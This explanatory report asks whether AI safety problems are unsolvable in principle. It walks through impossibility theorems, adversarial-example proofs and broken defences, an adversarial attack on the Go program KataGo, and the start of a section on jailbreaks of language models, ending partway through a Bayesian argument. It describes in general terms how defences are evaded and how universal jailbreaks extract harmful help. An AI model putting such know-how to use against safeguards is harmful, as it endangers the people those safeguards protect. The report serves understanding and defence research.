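# How claims that an AI safety problem is unsolvable in principle have held up

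## What it means for a safety problem to be unsolvable in principle

An impossibility result is a proof that no method can meet a stated goal under stated assumptions. Logic and computer science have many such results, the best known probably being Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can tell, for every computer program, whether the program will ever stop running. Researchers, officials and companies have made similar claims about AI safety, particularly about five problems: adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them), jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give help its makers trained it to refuse), prompt injection (text planted in a web page or e-mail that a model follows as if its user had written it), the removal of watermarks from AI-generated content, and hallucination (plausible falsehoods that a model presents as fact). Some of these claims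 are theorems and others are informal arguments, but people use "unsolvable" for both.

### Three claims behind one word

A theorem permanently settles only the exact question it addresses. If someone proves that no detector of a certain kind can exist, they don't need to survey past detectors, and no later invention will overturn the result unless the proof contains a mistake.

An argument from architecture starts from how engineers have built a system and concludes that anything built that way will keep the fault, however much they patch it. Fred Cohen, who gave the first formal account of computer viruses, began from such an argument. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) argues that preventing viruses may be infeasible where users want to share programs widely. Even if that is true, users can avoid the problem by running a machine that takes no programs from outside. Few people would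 accept that restriction, but it is logically possible. Any argument from architecture should therefore be judged by what people would have to give up to use a different design.

The remaining kind of claim is an extrapolation from failure. People who make it reason that because capable people have tried for years and attackers have broken every attempt, the next attempt will break too. A record of failure can be good evidence, and for a practical decision it may be better evidence than a theorem about an idealised version of the problem. But its strength depends on who tried, how hard, and with what methods, and a single success refutes the claim. The claim becomes misleading when someone supports it with a theorem about a different goal, because that makes a poor track record look as certain as a proof.

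### What a theorem holds fixed

Every impossibility theorem has a goal, a set of methods that it covers, and assumptions about the attacker or the world. If any of these changes, the theorem remains true but may no longer apply. For example, the "no free lunch" theorems show that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. These theorems still hold, but they have not obstructed the rise of machine learning, because the problems people care about are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) notes that the equality disappears once the problems have more structure.

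Safety and security work very often aims for a worst-case guarantee, which holds for every input, including those an attacker picks. An average-case guarantee is weaker, promising only a small probability of failure on inputs drawn from a particular distribution. A model that fails on one in a million prompts from ordinary traffic has an excellent average-case result but no worst-case guarantee, because an attacker who finds one failing prompt can send it again. Brcic and Yampolskiy tie safety to the worst-case standard, which they describe as a game against an ideal adversary. Real adversaries have limited time and resources. A proof that a successful attack exists does not establish how much work is needed to find it, and a defence that increases that work from a minute to a month is an improvement even though it does not meet the worst-case standard.

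The value of a test result also depends on how hard the attacker tries. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the specific defence it targets. Cohen's paper gives a toy example in which a virus carries the number 1234567 on its first line, and a defender replaces the computer's "run" command with one that refuses any program beginning with that number. This defence always stops the original virus, but an attacker who has read the defence can get past it by changing the line to 123456. A defence can therefore have a very good average result against a fixed list of known attacks and still be useless against anyone who has studied it.

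The assumptions behind an impossibility result can also turn out to be false. Many results in complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs, have the form "no algorithm can do this quickly, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds". The hypothesis says that the time needed to determine whether some choice of true and false for a logical formula's variables makes the whole formula true grows exponentially with the number of variables. Cook (2026) recounts in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Anthropic and OpenAI both posted proofs in October 2026 that the hypothesis is false, and that a simpler refutation followed within about a month. Every lower bound that relied on the hypothesis lost its support, but almost nothing changed in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the algorithm behind its main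 theorem tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers every input that would fit in any computer's memory. The status of an impossibility result and the practical difficulty of the problem can therefore change independently.

For any claim that a safety problem is unsolvable, we can ask what people claimed, what anyone actually proved, which assumption a builder can drop, and what the measurements show.

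### Five kinds of impossibility

Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey sorts the impossibility results that bear on AI by the mechanism that produces them:

- Deduction: no formal procedure can settle every question of a certain type with certainty, as with Turing's result on whether programs halt.
- Indistinguishability: different hidden causes produce the same observations, so no amount of data separates them. A person's behaviour, for instance, does not by itself reveal which part comes from preferences and which from poor planning.
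- Induction: finite experience fits many incompatible models of the world, and the data alone cannot pick out the right one. The no free lunch theorems belong here.
- Trade-offs: several desirable properties conflict, so that no system has them all. Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting rules is the standard case.
- Intractability: a solution exists, but finding it takes more time, memory or human attention than anyone has.

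The categories leave AI developers with different options. A new source of information or a new assumption can overcome an indistinguishability result, but more data of the same kind can't. A trade-off forces a choice, which may be easy if one of the conflicting properties matters little in the case at hand. Intractability is hardly impossibility "in principle", since approximate answers or special cases may be easy to compute. According to the survey, the deductive results, which include most of the famous ones, rule out guarantees of 100% security. That is a real loss for anyone who needs such a guarantee, but the theorems don't establish how much it matters for everyone else.

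The survey also marks which of the results have been proved. "Unexplainability", the thesis that some decisions of an intelligent system admit no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible, is marked "no", since the argument for it rests on treating an explanation as a formal proof and then applying known limits on proofs. Goodhart's law, roughly that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, is useful but also marked "no". Other results are marked "yes" under conditions such as perfect information and infinite speed.

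### Computer viruses

Computer security met the question decades before AI safety did. Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an evolved one. A perfect detector would be a procedure D that takes the text of any program and returns "true" if that program is a virus and "false" if it is not. Cohen proved that no such D exists, by making a program refer to itself:

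1. Suppose that D exists.
2. Write a program, CV (for "contradictory virus"), that runs D on CV's own text.
3. Have CV infect other programs if D returns "false", and do nothing harmful if D returns "true".
4. If D returns "true", CV infects nothing. It is then not a virus, and D was wrong.
5. If D returns "false", CV goes on to infect. It is then a virus, and D was wrong again.
6. D errs on CV whichever answer it returns, so D is not a perfect detector after all.

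Since the recipe works against any candidate D, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers this yes-or-no question correctly for every input. The argument is essentially Turing's, and Rice's theorem later extended it to practically any interesting property of what programs do. Some writers have since used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent AI. Cohen got two more results the same way. No procedure can tell in every case whether two programs are variants of one virus. Watching what programs do doesn't avoid the detection problem either, because whether a program's behaviour is viral can depend on its input, and judging the input raises the original problem again.

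The theorem rules out only a detector that makes no mistakes on any program. A detector that makes few mistakes, or whose only mistakes are false alarms, is consistent with it. For example, a scanner that flags every program never misses a virus, though it is useless. Cohen's definition of a virus also differs slightly from what matters to users. Nobody wants protection from a compiler (a program that translates source code into runnable form) that compiles a new version of itself, but it counts as a virus under his definition.

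We can therefore drop the assumption of zero error, as Cohen did in the same paper. To catch a large number of viruses, we might accept many false alarms and even some missed viruses. Cohen also predicted that attackers who knew a detector's alarm threshold could write viruses that stay below it, so the two sides would go "back and forth".

Cohen held that someone can write a virus to evade any given detector, and that someone can also write a detector to catch any given virus. These claims are consistent because whoever writes second can design their program around the first. Computer scientists later proved an exception to the second claim, showing that some viruses evade every error-free detector by evolving to carry a copy of the detection program inside them. 0xjet (2024), in *Two impossibility results in computer virology*, counts the existence of undetectable viruses, along with Cohen's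 theorem, among the most important impossibility results in the classic study of computer viruses.

Antivirus companies built an industry on scanners that compare files against patterns taken from known viruses, adding patterns as new viruses appear. These scanners catch much of what is in circulation, miss some new viruses until the next update, and occasionally quarantine a harmless file. Cohen's theorem implies that these error rates cannot all be zero, but it doesn't predict how high they will be. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans (2017) concludes, as most security engineers would, that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and that the problem should be redefined. The theorem's limit has still mattered in practice. Nobody has sold a scanner that works permanently without updates, and companies still bear the cost of supplying them.

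### Program obfuscation

Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same job but nobody can understand its code. Programmers have long done this by hand, often to protect commercial software, and others have regularly undone it. Cryptographers wanted a method that was provably secure. The natural goal was a "virtual black box", meaning that anything people could efficiently work out from the obfuscated code, they could also work out by feeding inputs to the program and reading the outputs, without seeing any code.

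In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, first presented in 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) proved that no general method can scramble programs so that their code reveals nothing beyond what their inputs and outputs reveal. The proof again feeds programs to programs. One program, the "vault", holds a secret password and returns a secret message when it receives that password, and zero otherwise. Another, the "tester", accepts any program, runs it on the same password, and returns 1 if the secret message comes out. Somebody who has the code of both, however scrambled, can give the vault to the tester and see a 1. Somebody who can only send inputs and read outputs will never guess the password, and so cannot distinguish the vault from a dummy that always returns zero. Barak and colleagues also constructed single programs whose original source code can be quickly reconstructed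 from any efficient program that computes the same function, even though inputs and outputs alone are not enough to recover even one particular bit of it.

"On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" also proves its result for obfuscators with unlimited computing time and for obfuscated programs that are correct only with high probability. The result extends to practical-looking programs, since for some encryption and signature schemes that are secure by the usual definitions, any program that runs the scheme reveals the secret key. However, the paper calls its counterexample "somewhat contrived", leaves open whether some useful class of programs might still be obfuscated, and proposes two weaker definitions that its proof does not rule out.

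One of the weaker goals is indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, and one of them is obfuscated, no efficient test can tell which of the two it was. The theorem doesn't rule this out because the definition doesn't require any particular secret to stay hidden. If every program that computes a certain function reveals the secret, the obfuscated program may reveal it too. Researchers found uses for indistinguishability obfuscation in cryptography and complexity theory in over a hundred papers, although it had looked like a weak substitute.

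Building it took almost two decades, and for most of that time an extrapolation from failure would have looked sound. Every construction needed some new mathematical assumption made up for the purpose, and other cryptographers broke several of them. Then Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave a construction that rests on four assumptions that cryptographers had introduced for other purposes, each in a strong form that puts the problem beyond even attacks somewhat faster than exponential:

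- In certain pairs of mathematical groups linked by a map called a pairing, the value g^xy looks random to someone who sees only g^x and g^y.
- Systems of linear equations with a small error added to every equation look random.
- Systems of linear equations with large errors in only a few of the equations look random.
- Some function stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.

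The cryptographer Yuval Ishai told Quanta Magazine (2020) that "barring a really surprising development, these assumptions will stand", and that the result should silence the sceptics. By asking for slightly less, researchers had in theory reached a goal that an impossibility theorem had seemed to rule out.

Antivirus software worked tolerably well despite a theorem against it, but nobody can yet use indistinguishability obfuscation, which has a theorem in its favour. *Obfuscation (Part II)* (Vitalik, 2026) estimates that running one of the mainstream constructions would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. A newer design called diamond iO reduces the computation required to what Vitalik calls "planetary" levels. That is still infeasible, and the design's speed depends on much less tested assumptions.

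Its four assumptions could also still fail. Cini, Lai and Woo (2025), in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*, note that the constructions from well-founded assumptions are insecure against an attacker with a quantum computer. The candidates meant to resist one rely on non-standard assumptions, many of which are already broken, according to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*. A more immediate worry arose in December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without saying publicly which. The US National Security Agency had just told operators to check their systems for a list of algorithms that includes pairing-based cryptography, the branch from which the first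 of the four assumptions comes. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) concludes from the list that elliptic curves of the common 256-bit size are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and takes the mention of pairings as a further hint. He says explicitly that he is reading between the lines. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already favoured larger curves and the list might have looked the same with no new attack behind it. Even if Valsorda is right, an attack that makes 256-bit curves unsafe need not break the assumption itself, which concerns how the difficulty grows as the groups get larger. Such an attack could be the kind of surprise that Ishai set aside, but the public evidence does not settle whether it is.

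## Adversarial examples in image classifiers

Of the five problems, adversarial examples have the longest record of failed defences and probably the most theorems. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network output a chosen wrong label. They succeeded for every network and image they tried. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", although people could hardly tell them from the originals.

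Random noise has a much weaker effect than targeted changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the classifier was still right about half the time. Targeted changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. The errors therefore sit in small pockets that random sampling almost always misses and a directed search finds. Many altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images, so the fault was not specific to one training run.

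Other researchers proposed defences, and attackers broke most of them quickly. By 2018 several groups were asking whether the failures had a mathematical cause.

### The inevitability proofs

The proofs rely on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces. In such a space, any region that holds a noticeable share of the points lies close to nearly all the other points. So if a classifier gets a noticeable share of the inputs in that space wrong, nearly every input is close to one it gets wrong, however the classifier works.

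The simplest case has inputs made of n independent numbers, each from a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. Write Φ(t) for the probability that such a number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. The argument needs one theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, and runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a classifier errs on a share m of inputs.
2. By the inequality, the share of inputs within distance ε of an error is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + ε).
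3. Set ε = −Φ⁻¹(m). The expression becomes Φ(0), which is one half.
4. So at least half of all inputs lie within −Φ⁻¹(m) of an error.

For an error rate of 1%, that distance is 2.33. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers, and a Gaussian input of that size has a typical length of √3072, or about 55. A change of about 4% of that length is therefore enough to turn half of the inputs into errors, and a change of about 8% is enough for 99% of them. Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, to one in a million, only roughly doubles the distance, to 4.75. The argument does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors.

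For example, a classifier might err whenever one particular coordinate of the input exceeds 2.33. That coordinate is typically near zero, so an attacker needs to move it by about 2.33. The attacker can leave the other 3,071 coordinates alone, even though they supply nearly all of the input's length. This arrangement is the best one for the defender, because any other arrangement of the same amount of error would also put errors within 2.33 of at least half of the inputs.

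The Gaussian proof is alarming when change is measured by ordinary straight-line distance, which combines the changes across all the pixels. Most tests of image classifiers instead limit the largest change to any single pixel value. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, extended the inequality to that measure, and the figure for the Gaussian case is again 2.33. Under that measure, an attacker may have to shift some coordinate by more than two standard deviations, which would be noticeable, so the proof shows almost nothing about imperceptible changes.

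Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on artificial data in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first circulated as "Adversarial Spheres". Their classifier had to tell which of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, a point lay on. After training on 50 million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. A directed search still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, while the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. They also proved that, in n dimensions, the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(accuracy)/√n, or roughly 0.1 for a 1% error rate when n is 500.

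That theorem applies only to classifiers that make errors. A simpler network, whose form suited the task, learned the boundary perfectly from the same amount of data and had no adversarial examples. When it was trained on only a million points, it did have adversarial examples, though random testing still found no errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another way to build a nearly perfect robust classifier for the same spheres. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that if a similar result held for real images, defence would still be possible but would require better generalisation, meaning fewer errors on new inputs.

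Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, allowed almost any distribution of images. They treated each image as a point in a cube whose sides are the brightness ranges of the pixels. For any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, they proved that a random member is either misclassified already or within straight-line distance ε of a misclassification, with probability at least

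1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. A class spread evenly over all possible images has U = 1, and a change of length 1 is enough to endanger more than 99.9% of its images.

But U rises extremely fast as the class becomes less spread out. Suppose that the images in a class never use the top tenth of any pixel's range and are otherwise completely random. With 3,072 values per image, U is then above 10^140, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε passes about 7. The usual test on CIFAR-10 lets an attacker change each value by up to 8/255 of its range, a straight-line distance of at most 1.74. Real photographs are far more restricted than the images in this example. When the limit is on the largest change to any single value, Shafahi and colleagues found that their bound guarantees nothing for large images. They also found that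 some sets nearly match the bound, so a better proof could not strengthen it much.

"Are adversarial examples inevitable?" also lists several cases in which classifiers might still resist attack, such as when the data is packed into a small part of the cube of possible images, when the classifier may answer "don't know", and when attacks exist but take too much computation to find. It calls the question in its title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how changes to an image are measured.

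*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) instead assumes that a smooth generator produces images from a list of d independent Gaussian numbers, as some image-generating networks do. If the generator magnifies distances by at most a factor L and no class makes up more than half of the images, then for over 80% of images, some change of length at most 2L alters the label. A typical image has a length of at least about √(d−1) on the same scale, so the change is relatively tiny when d is large and L is small. The result holds for every classifier, including human vision. Fawzi and colleagues therefore concluded that if people do resist small changes, no smooth generator with a large d can describe natural images.

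They also compared their limit with actual networks. For CIFAR-10, it implied that a quarter of images have adversarial changes of at most 10% of the image's length as a vector. The most robust network they tested failed with changes of 0.2%, a fiftieth of that. So even if their model of images was right, the limit explained little of the weakness they measured.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved the most general of the 2018 results in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. If the inputs form a concentrated space, any classifier with a constant error rate, say 1%, is vulnerable to small changes at nearly every input. The proof applies concentration twice, first to show that at least half of the space lies close to the errors, and then to show that nearly all of the space lies close to that half. The Gaussian and spherical results follow as special cases. *Computational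 Concentration of Measure* (2019) adds that when the coordinates of the input are independent, an attacker can find the changes efficiently, so the difficulty of the search doesn't generally protect classifiers of such data. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether photographs form a concentrated space, which a defender would want to test.

### Whether real images are spread out in this way

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raised an early objection on this point, noting that the natural images of a class may be a tiny fraction of the region of inputs that a network assigns to that class. If those images all lie far from the region's boundary, a proof that most of the region lies near the boundary does not explain why natural images are vulnerable.

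In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether image data are concentrated, meaning that every region with a noticeable share of the images grows to cover nearly all of them when expanded slightly. They looked for a region that didn't grow this much by drawing boxes around dense clusters of images and treating everything outside the boxes as errors. On CIFAR-10, they found a region holding 5.94% of test images that grew to only 18.13% when expanded by 8/255 in every pixel value. A classifier that erred everywhere in that region and nowhere else would keep about 82% robust accuracy, which is the share of test images a classifier still labels correctly under the strongest known attack within a fixed size of change.

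The comparison was fairer when they matched the error rate of a real classifier trained by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. Concentration could then account for errors on about 29% of images under attack, while the classifier erred on 53%. On handwritten digits, the two figures were 8.3% and 10.7%, so the digit classifier was already close to the estimated limit.

Prescott and colleagues later searched among regions with flat boundaries and found some that expand much more slowly, which raised the estimate of achievable robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 82% to above 93%. The theorem's conclusion holds only if every possible region expands rapidly, so one counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't rule out 93% robust accuracy on this data. Nobody has built a classifier whose errors lie in these regions, however, and finding one may be very hard.

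Measurements of the distance between classes support the same conclusion. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) compared images from different classes in four data sets. The closest two training images of different classes in CIFAR-10 differ by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the standard attack may change each value by at most 0.031. Classes in the other data sets were also far enough apart, except for a few duplicates and very noisy images.

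Yang and colleagues then proved that if all possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and resists every change smaller than r. It assigns each input to the class with the closest member, so an attacker who moves an input by less than r cannot bring it closer to another class than to its own. Building this classifier would require knowing every image that could belong to each class, which nobody does. If the available images are representative, the result therefore shows that a good classifier exists, but not how to train one.

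*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) shows that if a classifier resists changes of size ε, most images in at least one class must be packed into a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. The paper calls such data "concentrated", which is nearly the opposite of what the word means in the earlier papers. If every class is packed in this way and the classes are also separated, a robust classifier exists. The earlier theorems remain true because they assume data that is sufficiently spread out. Pal and colleagues take human vision and classifiers with proofs of partial robustness as a sign that natural images are probably packed.

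None of this contradicts the 2018 proofs. In those proofs, whether robust image classifiers can exist depends on a property of images, and later measurements suggest that images mostly lack it.

### The supposed cost in accuracy and model size

Another argument is that robust classifiers can exist but must be less accurate on ordinary images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for an artificial data set in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. One feature of each input matches the correct label in, say, 95% of cases, and many other features are each weakly correlated with the label. A classifier that averages the weak features can be almost perfectly accurate, but an attacker can reverse the average by shifting each of them slightly. Any classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is then at most 19% accurate on attacked ones. A classifier that uses only the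 strong feature is 95% accurate on both, provided that the attacker's changes are too small to flip that feature.

The proof applies only if an attacker's small changes can make the classes overlap. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that this does not happen in standard image data. The researchers found instead that robust training methods had unusually large gaps between their results on training images and on new ones, and that dropout, a common technique against overfitting, narrowed the gap. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) discusses another setting where the trade-off vanishes with unlimited data, and proposes using extra unlabelled images to reduce it. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) traces the conflict partly to the usual definition of robust error, which sets different targets for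 accurate and robust classifiers.

In practice, robust classifiers are still less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary ones, but the gap has narrowed. The classifier of Madry and colleagues labelled 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the best robust classifiers now label nearly 94% correctly, against almost 100% for ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (2026) treats the remaining gap as a hidden drawback and measures it by comparing robust models with ordinary models of the same architecture. Accuracy and robustness probably would not have improved so much together if they were in direct conflict on these images.

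In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a law relating a model's smoothness to its size. It applies to models that fit n training examples with noisy labels more closely than the noise should allow, where each example has d dimensions and the inputs satisfy a concentration condition like the ones above. The output of such a model must change steeply somewhere unless the model has roughly n × d parameters. The law does not rule out smooth models, but they need about d times as many parameters as merely fitting the data does. Taken literally, it requires about 154 million parameters (50,000 × 3,072) for CIFAR-10. The relevant dimension of real images is probably well below the number of pixel values, which would lower the requirement. Some leading robust models have about 267 million parameters and are still far from fully robust, so model size alone does not explain the gap on CIFAR-10.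 However, many of them train on extra synthetic images, which increases n and therefore the number of parameters required.

A recent theorem restricts the networks instead of the data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), as its title indicates, covers most networks of the type long standard in image recognition, which leaves open whether deliberate training can produce one of the exceptions.

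### Defences and the attacks that broke them

Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image most increases the network's error. A defender can make the gradient useless to an attacker, for example by rounding pixel values to a few coarse levels or by adding randomness. The network still misclassifies some slightly altered images, but the standard attacks no longer find them.

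In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a major machine learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on hiding the gradient. The researchers replaced the steps that hid it with smooth approximations and averaged over the randomness, which broke six of these defences completely and the other partly. According to Shafahi and colleagues, the defences used varied methods, including compressing the image, switching off parts of the network at random and redrawing the image with a generative model.

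Two years later, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences. By then researchers knew to test a defence with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to it. Most of the thirteen papers had tried to do this, but their attacks were too weak or didn't target the defence's critical component. In 2025, stronger adaptive attacks broke defences for language models too.

Adversarial training, as Madry and colleagues developed it, has held up, so the failures of other defences don't show that every defence will fail. The method generates attacks against the network throughout training and teaches the network to label the results correctly. Athalye and colleagues found that it performed roughly as its inventors had reported. Its inventors never claimed complete robustness, and later attacks have lowered its accuracy under attack by only a few points.

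Testing has also improved. The public leaderboard RobustBench runs a fixed set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, on every entry. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks when AutoAttack may overestimate robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an automatic check that detected 11 of 12 defences known to hide their gradients. A fixed test can still mislead, as when one recent entry scored 75.3% under AutoAttack but 73.1% under an adaptive attack.

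### Robust accuracy since 2018

The best-documented benchmark is CIFAR-10 with attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8/255. Madry and colleagues' model classified about 47% of the attacked images correctly, which a stronger attack later cut to 44%. Sven Gowal and colleagues reached about 66% with much larger networks and additional images. ShengYun Peng and colleagues passed 71% in 2023 with an improved architecture and 50 million synthetic images, and Brian Bartoldson and colleagues set the next record in 2024.

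| Year | Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Madry and colleagues | 87.3% | 47.0% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Progress was fast until 2020, then slowed to about two points a year, and may since have stopped. *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, collected 98 models from this leaderboard. The newest dated from 2024, so 73.7% was apparently still the record.

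These scores cover only the type of change that the models were trained against. *Auto-ART* tested ten leaderboard models and found that their worst results across several measures of change were, on average, 23.5 percentage points worse than their results for a single measure. An attacker outside a benchmark may use any of these types of change, rotate the object or put a sticker on it.

People also make mistakes on this test. Bartoldson and colleagues showed a small group of people the altered images that had fooled their best model, and estimated from the answers that human accuracy would level off near 90%. The attack sometimes changes such a small picture so much that it no longer clearly shows the original object. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that the classes are well separated, because an altered picture can stop looking like a frog without coming near any particular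 photograph of a cat. A robust accuracy of 100% is therefore the wrong target on this benchmark, and the best classifier is about 16 points below the estimated human accuracy.

### Certified defences

Some defences come with a proof, so no later attack can break the guarantee. The most widely used method for large images is randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues put into its standard form in 2019. It asks an ordinary classifier to label many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label gets a share p of the votes, then no change shorter than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. With σ = 0.5 and 99% of the votes, the protected distance is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. (In practice the program estimates p from a finite sample, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of error.)

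The formula uses the same function and geometry as the impossibility argument. Moving a Gaussian cloud of noisy copies by a given distance can change only a limited share of the votes, and the worst case is again a flat boundary.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in a thousand classes, against changes of up to 0.5 in straight-line distance. By 2022 Carlini and colleagues had raised this to 71% by cleaning the noisy copies with an existing image generator before classifying them. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) combines smoothing with adversarial training, using attacks on the averaged vote rather than the underlying network.

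Other certificates rely on limiting how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) uses networks with this limit because exact robust accuracy is generally intractable to compute, while these networks provide a lower bound on it with little computation.

Those certificates cover only small changes, up to a straight-line distance of 0.5. A limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value allows a distance of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image and about 12 on a typical ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels. Smoothing also has to run the classifier many times per image. But each certificate is still a worst-case guarantee for a particular image, so any general proof that such guarantees cannot exist for natural images must be wrong.

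### Go-playing programs

Go is in some ways a cleaner test, because nobody can dispute who won. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level, although amateurs could beat it. Its main trick was to lead KataGo into forming a ring of stones, which KataGo did not defend until it was too late. Human players could learn the same trick.

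In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues reported tests of three defences. They tested a version of KataGo trained on hand-made examples of such positions, another trained in repeated rounds against new attackers, and a third whose network had a different architecture. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

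The pattern resembles the one in images, although the attack changes no pixels and no known theorem implies that a Go program must have such weaknesses. High average skill didn't protect the program much, and training against known attacks taught it to handle those cases but not the general rule, even though the designers knew exactly what the rule was.

### Why progress has been slow

The slow progress does not confirm the concentration theorems. If they explained it, the best classifiers should be close to the limits that the theorems set, but on CIFAR-10 the record is 73.7% and the estimated limit is above 93%. The theorems are also weakest for the measure of change that this benchmark uses. They could still matter for other kinds of data or for larger changes.

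The evidence favours a more ordinary explanation, which is that robust classification takes far more data and computation to learn. Yang and colleagues found that robust networks did much better on their training images than on new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* also identifies generalisation as the difficulty and stresses the amount of training data. Many of the leaderboard gains likewise came with larger networks and millions of additional images.

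Bartoldson and colleagues tried to measure how far this could go by fitting curves to the robust accuracy of many models as they varied network size, the number of training images and the quality of the synthetic images. The curves rise slowly and level off near 90%, close to their estimate for people. They concluded that earlier record-holding models had wasted computation, and that getting far beyond their own 74% by scale alone is impractical. They were extrapolating from current training methods, and a better method could change the curves, but their estimate is probably still a better guide to the next few years than the geometric arguments.

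In 2025, Javier Rando and colleagues put some of the blame on research practice, arguing that weak evaluations had repeatedly hidden the lack of progress, even on "toy" problems such as small changes to images. They expected the problem to be worse for language models, because attacks on them are harder to define and defend against, and it is harder to tell whether a defence has worked.

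## Jailbreaks of language models

The theorems about small changes don't apply to jailbreaks. An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier has to keep the picture looking much the same, but someone writing a jailbreak can send a language model any text, which gives them far more to choose from. Defenders have more options too. A company that runs a model for its users can block some prompts and answers with a filter, which is a separate program or model, and it can close the accounts of people who keep attempting jailbreaks.

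Testers care mostly about universal jailbreaks, each of which works across most requests in a forbidden area such as biological weapons or hacking. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who tests safeguards at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that yields accurate harmful information every time, unlike a one-off lapse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models released that July, explains that the difference matters because serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would soon find the work impractical.

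### Behaviour that training makes rare

Developers usually make a model safe by training it further on good answers or on people's ratings of its answers. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) that, under certain assumptions, such training can't protect a model against every prompt, because it makes bad behaviour rare without removing it.

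They treat the model as a mixture of two components. One behaves badly and has a small weight α, while the other behaves well and has the weight 1 − α. When the model reads a prompt, the weights shift towards whichever component was more likely to have produced that text, as in Bayes' rule. For example:

1. Let the bad component have a weight of one in a million. The natural logarithm of its odds is then about −13.8.
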